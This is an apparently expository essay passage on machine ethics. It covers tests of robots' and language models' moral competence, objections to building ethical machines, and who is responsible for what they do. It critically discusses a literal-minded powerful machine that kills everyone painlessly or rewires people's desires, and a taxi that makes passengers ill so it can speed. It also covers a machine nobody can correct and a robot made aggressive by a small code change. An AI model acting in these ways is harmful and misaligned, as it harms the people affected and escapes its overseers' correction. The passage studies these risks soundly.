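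That objection is strong. People disagree about what to do in many of these dilemmas, so a program often passes by giving the answer that its author's theory requires. The author also knows the dilemma beforehand and usually writes its description, which can determine the verdict, as it does in HERA. Most importantly, a dilemma gives the robot a short list of options and the consequences of each. Walter's robot could answer the trolley case flawlessly and still read out his blood-sugar level to a room full of guests, because the trolley case doesn't test whether the robot notices that they are listening.

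Ordinary situations would in some ways be easier to use in tests than dilemmas. Tolmeijer and colleagues observe that runaway trolleys are exceedingly rare, and that in many areas of life experts and the public largely agree on how to behave. Tests based on ordinary situations would have less disputed answers and would be closer to a care robot's daily work.

Shim and Arkin built a robot that sits with people who have Parkinson's disease and their carers and intervenes if, for example, the patient starts yelling. They took its rules from medical guidelines and expert reviews, and evaluated it with people. Only three of the ten implementations that Nallur compares were evaluated with users. MedEthEx was not one of them, and he notes that nobody tried it in the setting it was designed for.

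Language models can read a case in plain English, which removes one old obstacle, but test designers still choose most of what the models are given. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026) reviewed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the moral competence of such models. Of these, 54% used artificial dilemmas and 96% used cases that don't change in response to what the model does. Three-quarters compared the model's verdicts with a reference answer, usually from crowd workers or experts.

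Snoswell and colleagues call this problem "moral packaging". The person who writes a test case leaves out nearly everything that doesn't matter morally, so the remaining details are clues to what does. They say, with rhetorical figures, that this does 99% of the work for the model and then tests it on the last 1%. The complaint applies equally to MedEthEx's three duty levels. Only one of the 69 papers gave models a raw stream of information, using text-based adventure games where the player has to work out what matters while playing. Only three tested whether a model can tell that it needs to know more, as the robot outside the burning room must.

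By their own standard, a good moral agent should be reasonable. Its verdicts should fall within the range that sensible people accept, and it should justify them adequately and treat similar cases alike. Its mistakes should be understandable. This standard suits a subject on which people disagree, although someone still has to decide where the acceptable range ends.

They also recommend changing the material to long recordings that nobody has cut down to the decisive moment. Walter's robot, for example, would be given sound and video of the whole party, with no indication that the request for cake is the part that matters.

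## Objections to giving machines ethical theories

Better tests might show whether Walter's robot behaves well at a party, but some critics think nobody should try to give it an ethical theory.

### Whether a machine can be a moral agent

One long-standing objection is that machines can't be moral agents because they lack consciousness, free will and feelings. Philosophers usually define an action as something an agent does because of its beliefs and wishes. A Roomba that steers around a sleeping cat has no beliefs or wishes about the cat, so on this view it has neither acted nor been kind.

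The Andersons reply that this confuses doing the right thing with being responsible for it. Praise and blame may require free will and intention, but a robot can tell a nurse about a missed heart drug, and cite the principle that led it to do so, without having either. In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), a reply by eight writers to critics of the field, the Andersons call the lack of responsibility a good feature. They don't want machines that are able to act unethically, and they want the people who designed and built a machine to take the blame for its bad behaviour.

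The reply works for the robot and the nurse, since the patient needs the nurse to come whether or not the robot deserves credit. *Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics* (Cave, Nyrup and colleagues, 2018) further separates the questions of whether a machine behaves acceptably, whether it can reason about ethical problems, and whether it has responsibilities or rights. On the second question, the paper considers how hard the ethical problem is for the machine. In one example, a system watches patients through a camera, infers their blood sugar and offers insulin when their blood sugar reaches a set level. Inferring blood sugar from video is hard, but the ethical part is trivial because somebody has already supplied the rule. A robot that has to use cases to learn when a patient's health outweighs the patient's autonomy has a real ethical problem to solve, and it can solve it without being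 conscious.

The objection that machines lack feelings is harder to answer. The Andersons say that an ethical robot must recognise people's feelings but shouldn't have any itself, because emotions often carry people away. The philosopher Erica Neely, another of the eight, adds that utilitarianism, Kant's ethics and virtue ethics don't require an agent to feel anything. That may be true of the theories, but feelings help people apply them. Jeremy's user knows that a father will mind about his gutters partly from having been disappointed too. A robot has to get this knowledge some other way, which is a practical handicap even if it doesn't rule the robot out.

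Winfield imagines a passer-by who stops a girl from walking into a hole in the pavement while she looks at her phone. He thinks the passer-by's good intention makes this a moral act and not merely a safety measure. Robots have no intentions, but he argues that an ethical robot puts its designers' intentions into effect. This view fits his own robots, whose rules his team wrote by hand, better than it fits a trained network, which may do things its designers never intended.

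The Andersons think it is wrong to fool vulnerable people into believing that a robot cares about them. The philosopher Alejandro Rosas would let care robots mimic feelings, and says this isn't deception if the robot really follows ethical principles. But a patient whose reminder robot tells her that she doesn't love it any more is likely to conclude that the robot has feelings, which is false, rather than that it follows ethical principles.

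### Whether safe machines would be enough

In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) make a broader objection. They question whether there is good reason to build moral machines, leaving aside whether it is possible. Researchers had argued that such machines were inevitable and would prevent harm, cope with complexity, win public trust, prevent misuse, reason better than people and teach people about morality. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reject all seven reasons and call for a moratorium on selling robots that are claimed to have ethical reasoning skills.

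Critics mainly argue that engineers already know how to stop machines from hurting people. Lift doors have sensors and lawnmowers have guards, so these machines don't need to reason about right and wrong. A machine also doesn't need a moral role just because it works where lives are at stake. For example, a program called Corti listens to emergency calls and estimates whether the caller is having a heart attack, but the human operator decides what to do.

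Fabio Fossa, a philosopher who wrote one of the replies, answers that Corti isn't autonomous. If Corti sent the ambulances itself, it would be doing a job that takes moral judgement when a person does it. He also describes a robot that feeds a patient who is very weak but thinks clearly. She decides to stop eating, but the robot keeps feeding her. It is safe in that it never hurts her physically, but many people would say it is doing something wrong.

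Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, agree that a toaster only has to be safe, but they give three kinds of case in which safety isn't enough. A machine may allow harm by doing nothing, it may have to weigh one person's safety against another's, or safety may conflict with something else, such as a patient's right to refuse medicine. Even in these cases, they would let the machine decide only where passing the decision to a person would be impossible, too slow or otherwise unsuitable.

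These cases show that a safe robot can behave badly, but not that it has to reason about ethics. The designer of Fossa's feeding robot could add a rule that it must stop when a competent patient refuses food. Rosas says much the same about today's care robots, arguing that the programmers use the ethical principles and the robot needs only the rules that follow from them. One of Formosa and Ryan's main examples has the same weakness. In it, a car that can't avoid a crash counts the pedestrians in each lane and swerves towards the smaller number. They call the car an explicit ethical agent because it acts on a utilitarian judgement. By Cave and colleagues' measure, it looks more like the insulin system, because counting the pedestrians is hard but the ethical problem is trivial.

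The case for machines that reason rests mostly on situations that designers can't foresee. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins would deal with those by restricting where complex machines work. Nobody could predict the moves of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, but those moves can't hurt anyone. Restricting where machines work is a sensible first step and suits a robot that delivers clean sheets, but it is much less useful for a robot that looks after someone at home, where almost anything can happen. Winfield accepts that robots are unpredictable because the world is, but he concludes that ethical robots would need tougher testing than other robots. He does not conclude that complexity is a reason to build them.

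He also doubts that ethics would make people trust robots, and points out that nobody had tested this in field trials. He thinks an elderly woman should be able to ask her robot why it did something, or what it would do if she fell. She might then come to trust it because it behaves as she expects, even if it has no ethical principles. The Andersons have more confidence in principles, and say that their approach "does not permit inconsistency". They haven't achieved this yet, because MedEthEx's second clause can make each of two treatments preferable to the other.

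In discussing misuse, van Wynsberghe and Robbins ask whether a robot should fetch an elderly person a fourth glass of wine. Neely says it depends on what the robot is for. A care robot that the person accepted for the sake of their health should probably refuse, although in palliative care the pleasure might matter more. A robot that serves only as an extra pair of hands should bring the wine, just as a grabbing tool picks up whatever its user reaches for. On Neely's view, much of the ethical decision is made when the person chooses the robot and agrees to its purpose.

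Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also worry that people who leave moral decisions to machines will get worse at making them. Formosa and Ryan reply that one robot in a laboratory won't have this effect, and that the danger depends on how many decisions people hand over. The Andersons hope instead that well-behaved robots will set a good example. Nobody seems to have measured either effect over years, though the chatbots that Lyu and colleagues tested shifted people's moral judgements for at least two weeks.

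The strongest remaining reason to give machines ethical theories is that we may learn about ethics by doing so. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins object that ethical theories have little to do with how people actually reason, so programming them won't explain human morality. But the Andersons mainly want to improve theories of how people ought to act, and the contradiction in MedEthEx's second clause shows how programming a theory can help. This is a reason to do research, which the proposed moratorium would allow. Winfield, who is sceptical about using ethical robots in the real world, called the moratorium premature because nobody had begun to develop such robots commercially. The moratorium would also be easy to evade, since a company can sell a robot that makes ethical decisions without advertising that it does.

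### Building in a disputed ethics

Ethical relativists hold that right and wrong depend on one's society or, in a more extreme version, on each person's opinion. If they are correct, building an ethical theory into a machine seems to impose one group's morality on everyone. The Andersons answer that relativism has consequences few people can accept. A relativist can't criticise a society that approves of slavery, or even say that tolerance is good everywhere. Customs differ, and experts haven't settled some questions, such as abortion, but it doesn't follow that all answers are equally good.

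This shows only that relativism is hard to live with, and it could still be true. But a relativist who ties morality to societies has no obvious reason to oppose ethical robots. A builder could program each robot with the standards of the place where it works, and the relativist would have to call the result correct there. Disagreement within a society is a bigger problem, because the robot can do only one thing, and people who disagree about what it should do will all have to accept the result.

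The Andersons respond with their rule that machines should act on their own only where ethicists agree. In Poulsen et al., they say that critics who think every ethical dilemma is a matter of life and death give up on the field too quickly. Their eldercare robot faces smaller dilemmas all day, such as whether to recharge or offer help.

This is a reasonable way to decide which jobs to give to robots, but it helps less once a robot has the job. The test of GenEth showed that ethicists can agree about most cases in an area and still disagree about some, so a robot working there will meet disputed cases. It would have to recognise them to hand them over, and the Andersons' robot has no way to represent that ethicists disagree. Somebody also has to decide who counts as an ethicist and how many dissenters it takes to break a consensus.

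Formosa and Ryan are less worried, because people make moral decisions all the time without waiting for agreement. They expect driverless cars to save thousands of lives a year, so disagreement about rare crashes affects how companies should program the cars, not whether to build them. This is a strong argument for allowing the cars, but it doesn't account for the difference between driving a car and programming one. A driver who swerves makes one choice in a moment of panic, while a programmer has months to make that choice for every car, so the public can reasonably expect a say in how the cars are programmed.

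Cave and colleagues point to courts, votes and public consultations as existing ways to reach compromises that people accept as good enough even when they disagree in principle. They suggest, as a first approximation, that a machine's behaviour should adequately preserve the interests and values of the people it affects. They leave open whose interests count, whether all interests count equally and what to do when interests conflict. The Andersons similarly proposed following majority opinion on driverless cars.

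Adam Poulsen, who designs care robots, would instead let each user's values guide the robot within fixed safety limits. This works for questions like how often the robot should start a conversation, but it can't settle whether the robot should keep a user's secret from a daughter who has to bear the consequences.

### A theory that a powerful machine follows to the letter

Jeremy only compares actions that its user has typed in. Suppose the user's list gave way to a planner that could search every physically possible action, in a machine powerful enough to carry out whatever it found. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, explore this with a story about a genie. It announces that it will return in fifty years to collect a consistent set of moral principles, which it will then enforce throughout the universe for ever. It has enormous power and takes every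 principle literally. They suggest what a machine like this might do with some familiar goals:

| Goal | Possible result |
|---|---|
| Maximise pleasure | The machine fills its surroundings with tiny digital minds that repeat one intensely pleasant experience |
| Maximise human pleasure | It alters people's brains so that every sensation is as pleasant as possible |
| Minimise human suffering | It kills everyone painlessly |
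| Satisfy human desires | It rewires people to want nothing except to lie quietly on the ground |

People's desires conflict, both with other people's and within the same person, so a machine can satisfy more of them by changing the desires than by changing the world. Fixed rules can also conflict, and they don't cover every situation.

This objection differs from the complaint that utilitarians sacrifice one person for the benefit of others. Someone suffers in the prank that Jeremy recommends, but everyone on the ground could be perfectly content. Most people are still horrified, which suggests that they value things other than pleasure or satisfied desires.

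A machine can know what its designers meant and still pursue the goal they actually gave it. Alcaraz's taxi, which might make passengers ill so that it may speed, could do this while understanding the rule about illness. The reply that a capable machine would know what people meant therefore doesn't answer the objection, even though today's language models can easily explain that "make people happy" doesn't mean operating on people's brains.

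A better reply is that the genie is dangerous largely because nobody can stop or correct it. Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton (2009), in *Machine Ethics and Superintelligence*, list four assumptions common in machine ethics: a machine can't redesign itself; humans are more powerful than it is, so they can give it reasons to cooperate; its builders can test it in conditions much like those in which it will work; and they develop it gradually, under supervision. All four hold for a pill-reminder robot, but they may all fail for a superintelligence, a machine that far outperforms the best human minds in nearly every field, especially if it can design more capable successors.

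The genie is therefore a good reason not to give a simple theory to a machine that nobody can overrule, but it is a weak objection to the Andersons' robot. Muehlhauser and Helm still recommend work on machine ethics, specifically on ideal preference theories, which concern what people would want if they knew more and reasoned better. Shulman and colleagues want the machine's values to reflect humanity's fully, but admit this is especially hard because people can't observe what causes their own moral intuitions. None of the prototypes comes close to meeting such a standard.

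In *Limitations and risks of machine ethics*, Brundage makes a more modest claim that also applies to ordinary machines. Machine ethics may make good behaviour more likely in some situations, but it can't guarantee it, because of the nature of ethics, the limits of computation and the complexity of the world. The prototypes support this claim, since even small sets of clauses gave bad answers in cases nobody had tried. Brundage adds that solving the technical problem still wouldn't ensure good results for society. A care robot might treat an old man well, and his family might visit him less because of it.

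### Turning an ethical robot against people

A robot can also behave badly because somebody has changed it. Vanderelst and Winfield found that a trivial change to the code of an ethical robot could make it competitive or aggressive. Winfield explains in Poulsen and colleagues that the robot's ethics occupied only a few lines of code, which made those lines a single point of vulnerability to attacks and accidents. People might also trick a robot into misbehaving without touching its code.

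Neely responds to worries about misuse by arguing that people can misuse almost anything. Someone can drop a heavy object out of a window, but that isn't a reason to make all objects light. Winfield agrees that hackers can attack any robot but thinks ethical robots are a special case, because so much harm could follow if someone corrupted their rules. Another reason to treat them as a special case is that, unlike a lawnmower without its guard, an ethical robot has to predict what will hurt people in order to protect them. Those predictions would also be useful for hurting people.

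The finding also counts against explicit principles, a popular design choice in the field. The Andersons favour them because people can read and check them, but principles that are easy to find are also easy to change. Hiding them would make a robot harder to inspect after an attack, so it is better to protect them, as Arkin does by requiring two-key permission for changes to his governor's prohibitions. That helps against outsiders and careless staff, but not if the keyholders themselves want to change how the robot behaves.

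### Who answers for the outcome

If machines aren't responsible for what they do, somebody else has to be. The Andersons say it is the designers and builders. That is simple when one team writes all the rules, but a care robot's behaviour depends on many people. Suppose it fails to tell the doctor about a missed heart drug until the patient is seriously ill. The overseer may have entered the wrong number of hours, an ethicist may have misjudged a training case, or the hospital may have used the robot on a ward it didn't suit. Each could have acted reasonably on the information available and still contributed to the harm.

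Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when nobody seems fully responsible for what a machine has done. Formosa and Ryan discuss two related worries, that people may blame the robot instead of its makers or owners and that there is no obvious way to punish a robot. They think regulation and convention can close most gaps. They describe a proposal to make everyone who uses a driverless car pay a tax or insurance premium to cover the risks the cars impose on others. They also compare a robot's owner to a dog's owner, who may be held responsible for a bite without having controlled the dog's every move.

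Insurance can compensate a victim, but it doesn't satisfy people who want to see a particular person punished. It may also do little to prevent the next accident if nobody finds out what went wrong. Explicit principles help here because an investigator can trace a decision by the Andersons' robot to a clause, and the clause to the cases it came from. If an agent learned from rewards instead, the investigator may find only a large set of numbers.

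Another option, keeping a person in charge of every important decision, may offer less protection than it seems. Ben Byford, a technologist and another of the eight writers, cites research suggesting that the occupants of a driverless car are unlikely to stay alert enough to take over in an emergency. A nurse who approves hundreds of a robot's suggestions in a shift might not examine them closely either. Blaming that nurse for a bad decision would be unfair if the hospital had left no time to check it.

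Whether a patient should have a robot instead of a nurse, and who should compensate her family if she dies, are questions of computer ethics, because they concern how people design, buy and supervise machines. A reminder robot can weigh the patient's health against her wish to be left alone, but it can't answer these questions. The hospital and the manufacturer have to settle them with her, preferably before the robot first gives her medication.
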